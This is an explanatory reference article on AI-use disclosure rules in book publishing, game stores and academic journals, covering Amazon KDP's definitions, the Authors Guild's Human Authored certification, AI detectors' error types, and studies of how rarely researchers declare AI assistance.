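# Self-disclosure requirements for AI assistance in publishing and creative markets

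## What a self-disclosure requirement is

A self-disclosure requirement is a rule that whoever creates or submits a work must state whether, and sometimes how, they used artificial intelligence (AI) to make it. Book platforms, academic journals, game and music stores and literary prizes have adopted such rules since 2023, mostly in response to generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. The rules rely largely on honest answers, because a platform or editor usually has only the finished work, which often does not show how the creator made it.

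A typical declaration is the one people make when they publish their own books through Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service. According to The Bookseller's *Amazon revises KDP guidelines to compel disclosure of AI content*, Amazon asked authors on the second screen of the upload form whether they had used AI tools "in creating texts, images, and/or translations in your book". Amazon explained in a note on the screen that it was collecting information about the use of such tools.

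### The five parts of a rule

Any self-disclosure requirement has five parts. The trigger is the kind or amount of AI use that obliges a creator to disclose. The recipient may be the platform, the editor or judge, or the public. The statement is the disclosure itself, which can range from a ticked box to a paragraph in a scientific paper. The check is whatever the recipient does to find out whether the statement is true. The sanction is what a platform, publisher or authority does to someone who fails to disclose.

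Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated content, which it defines as content that an AI tool produced, even if the author edited it heavily afterwards. Authors need not declare AI-assisted content, which a person made with help from AI, such as grammar checks or suggested ideas. Other organisations use different criteria. Valve, the company behind the PC game store Steam, exempts AI-powered development tools such as code helpers, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*. Creators often cannot tell which uses they must disclose, and under a vague rule two honest people who used AI in the same way may give opposite answers. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Oxford University Press updated its guidelines for authors and editors after a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear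 on when they should disclose AI use.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much to the creator as what triggers it. When Amazon introduced its question, the trade magazine Publishers Weekly reported that the company had no immediate plan to identify AI-written books publicly, and that it was unclear what Amazon would do with the answers. Valve, by contrast, publishes much of a developer's disclosure on the game's store page, according to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI Content on Steam* (2024). Under *Use of AI by Authors*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), medical researchers describe their AI use both in the cover letter, which goes to the editor, and in the paper, where any reader can find it.

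A yes-or-no disclosure is quick to give and easy to count, but an editor can do little with it. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, told authors to state in the methods section which tool they had used and how. Valve also asks developers to describe their AI use in their own words.

Rules for checking disclosures are harder to write. In its *Content Survey*, the form developers complete before release, Valve promises to compare the answers with the game and its store page. This should work for violence or nudity, which a reviewer can see on screen, but it works less well for AI use, because a painted background may look the same whether a person or an AI made it. Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines* describe a mix of machine learning, automation and human reviewers for checking books against all its content rules, from copyright infringement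 to hate speech, but include no test specific to AI.

Amazon's sanction for breaking any of those rules is to reject or remove the book, and the author can appeal. Under the ICMJE guidance, a researcher's failure to disclose may require corrective action and may in some circumstances count as misconduct. A sanction is different from a disclosure penalty, which affects people who followed the rule and is a drop in how audiences rate a work once they learn that AI was involved.

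### Bans, labels, marks and certificates

People often confuse self-disclosure with several other measures that deal with AI in creative work. A ban forbids the use of AI, whereas a disclosure rule permits it if the creator says so. A company can have both, as Valve does. It accepts most AI content if the developer declares it, but refuses adult sexual content that AI generates while the game is running, saying it could not be confident of keeping such material legal and within customers' expectations. A declaration can also help enforce a ban, as when a competition organiser has entrants confirm that they used no AI.

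A label is a notice of AI use that the audience can see. Some labels show what the creator declared, as on Steam, and are only as reliable as that declaration. A platform can also apply a label on its own judgement, without asking the creator. It then has to find the AI content itself, and it is responsible if it labels a human's work by mistake.

Machine-readable marking happens earlier, inside the AI system. The system places a signal in the file, such as a watermark or metadata, so that software can later recognise its output. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) covered plans by the AI company Anthropic to mark text written by its model Claude. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses both content credentials, which are a record of a file's origin attached to the file, and a watermark called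 SynthID. As long as the mark survives, marking doesn't depend on the creator's honesty. But it can only record that a system produced some content, so a novelist who takes a plot from a chatbot and then writes every sentence unaided leaves no mark in the manuscript.

A certificate that a work is human-made reverses the arrangement, because the people who disclose are those who did not use AI. The Authors Guild, an American association of professional writers, runs one called "Human Authored". According to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025), an author or publisher registers a book in a public database, and the book may then carry an official mark. Registration is voluntary, so shoppers cannot tell from a missing mark whether the author used AI, since the author may never have heard of the scheme.

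### Detectors and their two kinds of error

When a declaration is in doubt, many people turn to a detector, which is software that estimates from a finished work whether AI produced it. For text, the user pastes in a passage and receives a score, usually a percentage. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?* explains that these tools are themselves AI models, which learn to recognise statistical patterns common in the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These patterns include sentence rhythm and the predictability of each word. It is often unclear whether the percentage is the probability that a machine wrote the text or the share of the text that a machine wrote.

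A false positive occurs when a detector flags a human-made work as AI-made, and a false negative occurs when it passes an AI-made work as human. The false-positive rate is the share of human-made works that the detector wrongly flags. According to the Authors Guild, a false positive can lose an author their contract and reputation, while a false negative can damage readers' trust in authors and publishers. A stricter threshold for what score counts as suspicious catches more machine text but also wrongly accuses more people. The Guild also argues that skilled writers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, because language models learned from polished, edited prose and produce text that resembles it.

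Amazon's rule depends on how a text was produced, so even a detector that made no errors could not always determine whether a text must be declared. An author who rewrites an AI draft so thoroughly that few of the machine's patterns remain must still declare the text.

### What disclosure is for

The simplest purpose of a self-disclosure requirement is to tell buyers what they are buying. The Authors Guild's *Amazon's New Disclosure Policy for AI-Generated Book Content* describes months of talks with Amazon in which the Guild tried to keep customers from unwittingly buying AI-generated books. The Guild asked Amazon to show the disclosure on book listings, but Amazon had not agreed to do so when it announced the rule.

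Publishers have a legal reason to ask authors about AI use. A standard book contract contains an originality warranty, the author's promise that the work is their own. As the Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains, "original" here means what it means in copyright law, and American courts and the US Copyright Office hold that machine-made material lacks the human authorship that copyright requires. An author who puts more than a minimal amount of AI text into a manuscript without disclosing it may therefore give the publisher grounds to end the contract. If the author discloses it in time, the two sides can amend the warranty. The publisher also needs to know which passages copyright does not cover so that it can register the book correctly. The Authors Guild's updated advice to writers warns that knowingly hiding AI-generated content in a registration application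 can amount to fraud on the Copyright Office.

Editors and peer reviewers, by contrast, want the information because it helps them judge the work. Writing for the medical publisher JMIR Publications, Leung (2026), in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, compares an AI disclosure to a statement of funding or conflicts of interest. Leung argues that reviewers with little time can use it better if they know what the AI did, where, and which person verified the result. If a researcher had an AI system analyse the data, for instance, that belongs in the methods section with the other instruments. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from a remark that the authors "used AI".

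Disclosure can also help a platform manage the volume of submissions. The Authors Guild feared that AI-generated books would flood Amazon and displace human authors, and a platform that knows how many such books it receives can set its policies accordingly. Later in the same month, Amazon also cut the number of new titles a user could upload to three a day, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles*, although it said it had not seen a spike in publishing numbers. Unlike a disclosure requirement, a cap works even on dishonest people, such as someone who uploads machine-written books by the dozen and has little reason to answer the AI question truthfully.

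These purposes call for different rules. A platform needs only private answers to count AI books or shape its own policy, but those answers don't inform buyers. Generous disclosure serves editors best, and Leung advises authors to declare whenever they are in doubt. On a shop page, the same advice could make the label less useful to buyers. A reader commenting on the GamingOnLinux article argued that if asking a chatbot for feedback on a script counts, practically every game will carry the AI tag and the tag will mean little.

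The disclosure expected for a single book can differ by recipient. An older edition of the Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Authors* treated publisher, readers and Amazon separately. Suppose a novelist has a chatbot draft one scene and then rewrites every line of it. Amazon's rule requires a declaration because the tool created the original text, but under the Guild's advice the novelist need not tell readers. If the chatbot instead supplies a detailed outline of plot and characters and the novelist writes all the prose, the Guild advises telling both publisher and readers. Amazon requires no declaration in that case because it treats help with ideas as assistance. Amazon's definition depends on whether AI created the words and pictures, while the Guild is concerned with how much of the author's own invention the reader is getting.

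Disclosure also carries a risk for the author. The Authors Guild's *AI Best Practices for Publishers* (2026) asks authors to be transparent, but acknowledges that many of them fear being wrongly accused by editors, readers and imperfect detectors. An author with this fear may be unsure whether disclosing a little AI help will reduce suspicion or create it.

### How the rules arrived

Academic publishing was the first to set rules on AI assistance. COPE issued its position on 13 February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and joined other editors' bodies in ruling that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) issued guidance in May on how to acknowledge AI assistance, according to EMWA's *ICMJE Recommendations Update (May 2023)* (2023).

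Amazon introduced its question on 6 September 2023, the month after the author Jane Friedman drew wide attention to books on sale at Amazon under her name that she had not written. Valve announced its rules for Steam on 10 January 2024, according to TechRadar's *Valve softens its stance on AI-generated content* (2024). The new questions allowed Valve to accept most games that use AI.

Legislation came later and took a different approach. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has imposed transparency duties on those who provide or deploy AI systems (Kovalchuk, 2026, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*). Providers must add machine-readable marks that identify output as AI-generated, and deployers must label deepfakes and certain texts on matters of public interest. On 10 June, the European Commission had published a voluntary code on how to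 comply (European Commission, 2026, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). Providers whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks.

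## Declaring AI use in a book

Self-publishing platforms require authors to disclose AI use in a book as a condition of using the service. Authors who work with a publishing house usually have a duty to disclose it under their contract, even if the contract never mentions AI.

### Amazon's question and its definitions

Authors on Amazon KDP must declare AI-generated content when they publish a new book or edit and republish an existing one. The rule covers text, images and translations; narration is not listed. Images include the cover, so a novelist who wrote every word but made the cover with an image generator has to declare it. According to *KDP AI Rules 2026*, a guide from the self-publishing advice site Self Pub Hub, an author who answers "yes" to the question about AI content sees a menu for specifying which parts AI generated.

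To answer correctly, an author has to know how Amazon distinguishes AI-generated from AI-assisted content. A draft written by an AI tool counts as AI-generated "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards", while an author's own work counts as AI-assisted if they used AI to "edit, refine, error-check, or otherwise improve" it. But the upload form asks whether the author used AI tools "in creating" the book's contents. Someone who ran a grammar checker over their own draft might reasonably answer yes, although the correct answer under Amazon's definitions is no.

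The category depends on whether a person or an AI tool produced the first version, not on how much of the final text the tool wrote. Suppose two novelists each finish with a chapter that is half their own words and half a chatbot's. One started from the chatbot's draft and rewrote half of it, and must declare it. The other wrote a draft and had the chatbot rewrite half of it, and need not declare it, because Amazon seems to count this as refinement. Amazon sets no limit on how much an AI tool may improve a human draft. It also sets no minimum for generated content, so on a literal reading the author of a long novel must declare even a single paragraph from a chatbot.

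Without the clause on heavy editing, anyone who uploaded a machine-written book could claim to have edited it thoroughly, and Amazon would have to decide how much editing was enough for the book to no longer count as AI-generated. The clause matters most for translations. If an author has a chatbot translate a novel into German and then pays a native speaker to correct it, the translation still counts as AI-generated, however good the corrections are.

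Amazon has hardly changed the rule since introducing it. The forum post *Amazon KDP AI content guidelines* preserves the original wording, which differs from today's only in the last sentence. Amazon at first required authors to review and edit AI output to confirm that the tool had not based it on copyrighted works, which an author usually cannot know. It now tells them to comply with all applicable intellectual property rights. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared 94 archived captures with the live page and found the AI section unchanged since 20 September 2023, two weeks after its launch. Entangled Text sells an AI writing tool, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

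### Who sees the answer, and what Amazon does with it

Amazon does not show shoppers what authors declare. When the rule was new, Amazon planned to use the answers to shape its policies on AI content, according to the Authors Guild. Mary Rasenberger, the Guild's chief executive, wrote in a 2026 letter that Amazon "still refuses to make the info public". Jane Friedman, whose name had appeared on books she did not write, reproduced the letter in *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*.

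Amazon can remove a book if its AI disclosure is false. In a statement printed in The Bookseller in 2023, the company described accurate disclosure as part of its content guidelines, so a false answer violates them. Amazon KDP may also request more information about a book before putting it on sale, and it promises to investigate reports of possible violations promptly.

It is much less clear how often Amazon uses this power. Several websites that sell writing tools have described an enforcement drive in April 2026, but neither Amazon's guidelines nor the statement it gave Fortune that September mentions one. In the statement, quoted in *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026), Amazon said only that it takes "proactive and reactive measures" against content that violates its guidelines, whether AI-generated or not. The April drive is therefore unconfirmed, as is the number of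 books, if any, that Amazon has removed because of a false answer to the AI question. Claims of a stricter rule are no better supported. An IndieAuthor Weekly article said in November 2026 that KDP had tightened its AI rules over the year, but the article linked to no Amazon page, as Entangled Text pointed out.

The answers are private, so outsiders cannot compare them with the books. Rogelberg reports on a study led from Stony Brook University, in which researchers ran 14,419 self-published genre novels sold on Amazon between 2023 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the prose in 2,880 of them, about 20%, and more than nine tenths of the prose in nearly 1,000. If the detector is roughly right, most of those authors had a duty to declare, apart from any who had an AI tool rework prose they had written themselves, but only Amazon knows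 how many did.

Amazon did lower its limit on new books in 2026. Since 21 September, a KDP user may add only two new titles per format each week, according to *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026). An author can still publish two books in one week, each as an e-book, paperback and hardback. Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors, attributes the limit to the spread of AI-generated titles. In its own short announcement, Amazon mentioned only "a positive publishing experience for all authors".

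### Two other book platforms

Most publishing policies separate AI-generated from AI-assisted content much as Amazon does, according to *AI Disclosure*, a guide for writers from AI Apps for Authors. MyBibliotheca, a small book platform, took a different approach in November 2026 for authors who list books or offer advance copies to reviewers. Its *Disclosing AI on ARC and The Commons* (2026) describes a checkbox for any use of AI tools in the book. An author who ticks it must then choose at least one category of use: cover, text, translation, editing, brainstorming, narration or other. Editing, brainstorming and narration fall outside Amazon's rule. Readers see a small "AI disclosed" label on the cover image, which opens to show the categories. The book's page adds that the author reported the information and that nobody has independently verified it.

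The categories help keep such a broad label useful, since a reader who objects to machine-written prose but not to machine proofreading can tell the two apart. However, they do not show how much of a book AI produced, so a novel with one paragraph from a chatbot can carry the same entry, "writing or story content", as a novel written entirely by one.

Rakuten Kobo, an e-book retailer, has put more weight on refusing books. Its head, Michael Tamblyn, said the company had turned down 45% of the titles people tried to upload, according to Holloway. Tamblyn described this as a "writer first" approach to AI and argued that refusing many titles left staff more time for human authors. Screening this way does not depend on authors' honesty, but it risks rejecting people who wrote their own books. It is unclear how many of the refused titles were AI-generated, or how many human authors were refused.

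### The duty inside an ordinary publishing contract

A contract that predates generative AI can still oblige an author to disclose AI use through its originality warranty, the author's promise that the work is their own. The warranty doesn't explicitly require disclosure, but if the manuscript includes AI-generated text, the author can avoid making a false promise only by removing the text, or by telling the publisher and having the warranty changed or waived.

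The argument depends on reading "original" in its copyright sense, as the Authors Guild does. The Guild is more cautious about plot and characters. It says that an entirely AI-generated plotline, or characters adopted wholesale from AI, "may" also break the warranty. An author relying on Amazon's definitions could easily miss this, because Amazon counts help with ideas as assistance, which authors don't have to declare.

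The Guild considers an author in breach for using "more than a minimal amount" of AI-generated text. Lawyers call a smaller amount *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter legally. The Guild does not define the limit as a number of words, and it tells authors to disclose *any* AI-generated text, characters or plot they have incorporated. This is sensible advice, since a publisher may disagree with an author about what counts as "minimal".

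A contract clause specifically about AI removes some of the doubt. Under the Authors Guild's *AI-Related Model Publishing Contract Clauses*, which authors and agents can propose to a publisher, the author must disclose any AI-generated text in the manuscript and may not include more than "[a de minimis/5%]". The parties choose between the two bracketed options, which are far apart. In an 80,000-word novel, 5% is 4,000 words, about the length of a chapter, which hardly anyone would call trivial. The Authors Guild explains that the clause should make clear to authors that "original to the author" means the author, not AI, wrote the text. This suggests that some authors would not have understood that from the warranty alone.

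The author's promise covers the manuscript, so someone else's use of AI can make it false. A freelance editor may paste chapters into a chatbot without telling the author, which is roughly what happened with the cancelled novel *Shy Girl*, according to its author. A publisher's own editor could do the same. The Guild's model clauses therefore bar publishers from substantially editing a manuscript with AI, apart from basic spelling and grammar checks. Authors who hire editors would be wise to get a similar promise from them, because the publisher will hold the author to the warranty.

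Other model clauses require the publisher to get the author's written consent before using AI to narrate the audiobook, translate the book or produce its artwork. A human translator may use AI as a tool if the translation is substantially human work and the translator reviews and approves every word. Amazon's test is stricter in one respect, because a machine-produced translation stays in the same category no matter how much anyone reviews it afterwards.

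### Registering the copyright

Copyright registration in the United States also requires disclosure. According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, applicants must exclude AI-generated text from the claim if there is more than a *de minimis* amount of it. A publisher that files the application depends on the author for this information, because an editor cannot tell from a manuscript which paragraphs to exclude. An author who does not disclose AI use in order to protect the contract could therefore lead the publisher to file an inaccurate claim. The Authors Guild says that knowingly omitting this information can amount to fraud, so a publisher misled by its author is in a different position from the author.

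Some agents and publishers tell authors that using AI means losing copyright in the book. Friedman calls this untrue but concedes that the law is complicated. Copyright excludes only what the machine generated, and the author can still claim the rest. If a novel has a few AI-written passages, other people may be free to copy those passages. A mostly machine-written book may have very little left to protect, so a publisher would have good reason to want to know before paying for it.

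### The Authors Guild's advice in 2026

In 2026, the Authors Guild revised its advice to writers, adding a section on legal and professional risks and a framework for distinguishing uses of AI that raise different concerns. The new text also covers using AI as a research aid or sounding board, and using models that authors fine-tune (train further) on their own earlier books.

The Authors Guild published more specific guidance in April, while preparing the revision. The Guild advises authors not to use AI to write for them, but generally accepts its use for research and outlining. Authors who research with a chatbot should guard against copying its sentences, as they would against plagiarism, and put any ideas they take from it into their own words. If they deliberately use AI-generated material, for instance in a novel with a chatbot character, the publisher will probably agree, and the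 contract should record the use.

The advice on telling readers has become stricter. The older edition asked authors to disclose AI text when a manuscript contained an "appreciable (significant)" amount of it with little revision. In April the Guild asked authors to tell readers whenever AI had generated "more than a minimal amount of text", even if the author had revised it. A novelist who rewrote every line of a chatbot's scene didn't need to tell readers under the older advice, but probably should now, unless the scene is very short.

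### What publishers and agents ask

Publishing contracts are private, so it is hard to establish what the largest publishers and literary agencies now require. In older guidance, the Authors Guild said that many publishers were developing rules on authors' use of AI and advised authors to ask their editor. Agents have told the Guild that they receive more submissions that are clearly AI-generated. Neither statement gives the number of large publishers with an AI clause or of agencies that ask about AI on their submission forms. Until a publisher makes its terms public, an author can only assume that the originality warranty applies and ask about any other requirements.

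At a writers' conference in March 2026, Friedman spoke to small presses about the AI use they were finding in their contracted authors' work with the help of Pangram. Friedman came away with a "hunch" that between 25% and 50% of works, particularly in nonfiction, contained some AI-generated or AI-assisted text. This estimate is an impression from conversations, and it combines AI-generated and AI-assisted text, which most rules treat separately. The conversations do suggest that some presses have begun checking manuscripts as well as relying on what authors tell them.

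Publishers in Austria have adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). They had also considered an "AI-free" sticker but rejected it as unworkable. Disclosure under the contract goes to the publisher, whereas the sticker would have been for readers.

### The Human Authored mark

American authors can use the Authors Guild's Human Authored mark to reassure readers. The Guild launched it for members in January 2025 and opened it to other authors in early 2026. The mark is free for members, while other authors pay $10 a title and must verify their identity. Each author is limited to ten titles a year without special permission. The Guild also planned to let approved publishers license the mark for batches of books, starting in March. The Society of Authors handles certification for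 books published in Britain. In November 2026 the Writers' Union of Canada opened its own programme to almost 3,000 members, according to Entangled Text.

To use the Authors Guild's mark, an author signs an agreement for each book, promising that humans wrote all but a *de minimis* amount of the text. The Guild permits spelling and grammar tools that work on individual words, but not AI that rewrites full sentences. Authors may use AI for a title, an index or a table of contents. A book with an AI-generated cover cannot carry the mark, although the certificate covers only the text.

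Many books will therefore fail this standard without requiring an AI declaration on Amazon. If a writer drafts a memoir alone and then has a chatbot smooth most of its sentences, Amazon's definitions treat the chatbot's work as assistance, which the writer need not declare, but the memoir does not qualify as Human Authored. Buyers who took the absence of an AI declaration to mean that a book met the Guild's standard would be wrong about books like this one.

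The Authors Guild has already changed its definition, after authors complained that the original terms allowed AI for "researching, brainstorming, outlining". In its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*, the Guild accepted that those words could cover outlines detailed enough to replace an author's creativity, and it deleted the references to brainstorming and outlining. The definition still concerns only text, however. The Guild now says that having AI develop plot and characters "falls outside of the spirit" of the mark even if no AI-generated sentence appears in the book. An author who did this might still satisfy the literal definition, and it is uncertain whether the Guild could enforce anything beyond it. The Canadian programme allows AI for research and outlining, according to Entangled Text, so "Human Authored" on a cover may not mean quite the same thing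 in both countries.

The main criticism is that the Guild takes authors at their word. Friedman, a Guild member who has a marketing partnership with it, wrote that certification without independent verification "is not meaningful". Friedman was less worried about scammers than about legitimate authors who are not entirely honest about their AI use, do not understand the risks, or think their particular use is acceptable. A reader commenting on the article described how an author could certify a book wrongly but innocently, since over the years a manuscript takes, the author may forget that a chatbot once repaired a paragraph or may never learn that an early editor used one.

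Rasenberger replied that the mark rests on a contract. An author who registers a book knowing that it contains AI-generated text is liable for breach of contract and trademark infringement, and probably for consumer fraud. Rasenberger argued that few people would risk hundreds of thousands of dollars for a voluntary logo, and that most authors are honest. The Authors Guild adds that publishers also rely on authors' warranties without verifying them, and that nobody dismisses a book contract as an honour system. Each registered title has a number in a public database, so readers and other authors can look up a suspicious mark and report it.

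This addresses the worry about scammers better than Friedman's, because the threat of a lawsuit deters people who know they are lying but does little about an author who sincerely believes that a chatbot's line edits were trivial. Rasenberger's own account of liability applies to what the author *knows*. The comparison with book contracts is also imperfect, because a publisher has usually worked with the author and can withhold money, while a reader in a shop has only the logo to rely on.

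Enforcement will also be expensive. Rasenberger estimated that verifying a person's identity costs about $2 and that any lawsuit would cost six figures or more. After the identity check, roughly $8 remains from a non-member's first registration, so it would take about 12,500 such registrations to pay for one $100,000 lawsuit, before any spending on staff or technology. The Guild expects to start by sending warning letters and asking retailers to take books down.

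An alternative is to test the manuscript, which at least one company does. According to Friedman, Verify My Writing runs a text through the AI detector Pangram and awards a "certified human written" seal if it scores 95 or more out of 100. Rasenberger said that no detector is yet accurate enough for the Guild's purposes, but that the Guild would use one that was. Some supporters of certification think the demand for proof is misplaced. In The Book (and Bird) Room's *What "Human Authored" Means… to Humans* (2026), a writer who helped set up the Canadian programme recalls that one of the first questions about it was about verification, and objects to a "gotcha" trend of secretly feeding other people's work into detectors.

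Some also doubt that the mark is useful to an honest author. Friedman knew of no study showing that certified books were worth more in the market, and found that publishers were in no hurry to certify theirs. Lynch (2026) reports in *The detection wars* that Orna Ross, director of the Alliance of Independent Authors, also gives certification a low priority. But Friedman's copyeditor, an avid reader of fiction, said she would "absolutely value" a sign that a book was entirely human-written. Rasenberger agreed with critics who would prefer labels on AI-generated books, and said the Guild had offered its mark because neither Congress nor Amazon had provided such labels.

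## Declaring AI use in a research paper, and how many authors do

Journals ask more of researchers than Amazon asks of novelists. A researcher who used AI usually has to write a short statement naming the tool and describing what it did. Most journals that require a statement want it in the paper, so anyone can count how many papers include one. In studies covering 2022 to 2025, only 0.1% to 6% of papers declared AI use.

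### What journals ask for

Most journals refuse to list an AI tool as an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper. COPE adds that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The human authors are responsible for everything the tool produced, including invented references and copied sentences. The medical editors' committee, ICMJE, also forbids authors to cite AI-generated material as a primary source, so they cannot shift responsibility to a chatbot by citing it.

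Where authors disclose AI use depends on what the AI did. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* places writing help in the acknowledgments, where authors also thank human editors and proofreaders, and places AI use for data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Anyone who wants to repeat an analysis needs to know that a chatbot ran part of it. In January, ICMJE (2026) expanded its advice on AI into a separate section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, in which it asks authors, reviewers and editors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

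Elsevier, one of the largest journal publishers, provides a template for declaring AI use in its *Generative AI policies for journals*. Authors fill in the name of the tool and their reason for using it, then confirm that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility for the article. Elsevier prints the statement in the published paper under a separate heading. A diagram made with AI also needs a note in its caption. Elsevier advises authors to keep a private record of their AI use, such as saved prompts or drafts with tracked changes, because an editor may ask to see it.

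Other publishers ask for slightly more or less. Taylor & Francis also asks for the tool's version number, according to the policy quoted in Digital Scholarship's *Taylor & Francis Issues Expanded Guidance on AI Application for Authors, Editors and Reviewers*. IOP Publishing, which specialises in physics, only encourages authors to be transparent, according to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026). Authors who don't disclose AI use there may not be breaking any rule.

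### Language polishing

Organisations disagree most about language polishing, which is also the use that researchers declare most often. The table compares the advice in ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI* and COPE's position with the rules of three large publishers: Elsevier's policy, Springer Nature's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* and *Wiley AI Guidelines* (2025). The last row covers the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major AI conference.

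| Organisation | Where the statement goes | Language polishing |
|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Cover letter, plus acknowledgments or methods | Generally acceptable, but authors should still disclose it |
| COPE | Methods or a similar section | No exemption |
| Elsevier | A separate declaration in the paper | Basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation are exempt; substantive changes to sentences are not |
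| Springer Nature | A declaration at the end of the paper | Authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing |
| Wiley (April 2025) | In the paper, for example in the acknowledgments | Spelling, grammar and general editing are exempt |
| ICLR (2026 conference) | In the paper and on the submission form | No exemption |

AI conferences also differ in their rules. In 2025, NeurIPS, which is as prominent as ICLR, did not ask authors to declare using a language model only for writing, editing or formatting.

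Suppose a researcher in Brazil writes a paper in English and has a chatbot smooth every paragraph. Wiley requires no declaration if this counts as "general editing". Elsevier requires one if the chatbot makes substantive changes to sentence structure, which it almost certainly will. Elsevier also requires a declaration if the researcher writes in Portuguese and has the chatbot translate. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, explains that Elsevier wants readers to be able to see "where AI has played a meaningful role in the work". Correcting a comma is not a meaningful role, but it is less clear how much of a sentence AI must rewrite before its role becomes meaningful.

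Springer Nature used to tell authors that they need not declare AI-assisted copy editing, but the answers to common questions on its website now say that they should, even for light polishing. Its risk framework, set out in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026), is less clear. It sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red. Polishing is green, and the framework says only that disclosing a green use "enhances trust and transparency". Extensive copy editing is amber, which Springer Nature permits if authors disclose it. An author who read only the framework might conclude that a lightly polished paper needs no statement. It can also be hard to tell whether a use is green or amber. For example, comparing methodological options with AI is green, but having AI suggest a method is amber.

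Springer Nature forbids the uses of AI it classes as red. One of them is having AI generate a study's core reasoning without disclosing it, so failing to disclose is part of the violation.

Any broad definition of AI will also cover tools it wasn't meant to cover. In a comment on a Times Higher Education article about AI disclosure, one reader who had dictated with the voice-recognition program Dragon for many years because of a disability resented the idea of grouping it with ChatGPT. Elsevier exempts specialist assistive technology if the author uses it solely for accessibility.

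Some critics oppose any exemption for polishing. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that publishers should stop excusing "light editing" because it has no clear boundaries. Requiring authors to declare everything would remove that doubt, but would also produce many statements about grammar. Readers could easily skip those if each statement gave the purpose of the AI use.

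A common standard may eventually replace publishers' differing rules. The publishers' association STM is drafting one with COPE, the International Science Council and the Global Young Academy, and has opened a first consultation, according to its *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*. Until they finish, a researcher who resubmits a rejected paper to another publisher will need to check that publisher's rule.

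### How many published papers carry a statement

The ICMJE warns editors that authors might not disclose AI use even when asked. The largest attempt to measure how often authors disclose it is by He and Bu (2025) of Peking University, in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. It covers 5,114 journals, all from the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking, and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025.

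In January 2025, 3,556 of the journals required authors to disclose AI use. He and Bu could identify no policy on authors' use of AI in writing at another 1,529, while 27 banned it and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. The editorial office of one of these two, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, explained that it did not ask for disclosure because it could not screen for AI consistently. When He and Bu looked again in October, the number of journals requiring disclosure had grown by nearly 800.

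He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text the papers contained. They pooled the adjectives from all the abstracts in a group, such as one month's papers in journals with an AI policy. Language models use some adjectives more often than people do, so the mix of adjectives shifts as AI text becomes more common. He and Bu modeled each adjective's frequency as (1 − α) times its frequency in human writing plus α times its frequency in AI writing. Their "AI content proportion" is the value of α that makes the observed adjectives most likely.

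From 2023 the proportion rose steeply, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Three other methods, including a count of words typical of chatbots and a commercial detector, showed similar trends. The rise was fastest in the physical sciences, in journals with mostly open-access papers, and among authors from countries where English is not the main language.

The study's title treats this as a failure of the policies, but nearly all of them permit AI use if authors declare it. There is little reason to expect such a rule to reduce AI use, just as requiring authors to declare funding does not reduce funding. He and Bu make a similar point, writing that preventing AI use is "neither practical nor necessary". They also did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, so some of the papers may have appeared before their journal had a rule, or too soon afterwards for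 it to have had an effect.

He and Bu's count of actual disclosures is a better test of the rules. They obtained the full text of 164,579 papers, 75,172 of them published since 2023. They used software to search the text for phrases that might reveal AI use, then a language model to judge whether each passage declared AI help with writing. Only 76 of the papers published since 2023, about 0.1%, had such a declaration. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025.

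Two thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. This suggests that authors who had to disclose AI use were hardly more likely to do so than authors who didn't have to. The evidence is weak because there are few papers, some dates are missing, and journals differ in how many papers they publish. Still, if many authors had followed the rule, the difference should have been much larger.

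### What the 40-to-1 ratio measures

He and Bu also compare the estimated AI content with the disclosure rate. For the first quarter of 2025, they calculate a ratio of about 40 to one and conclude that only one in 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) reported the result similarly.

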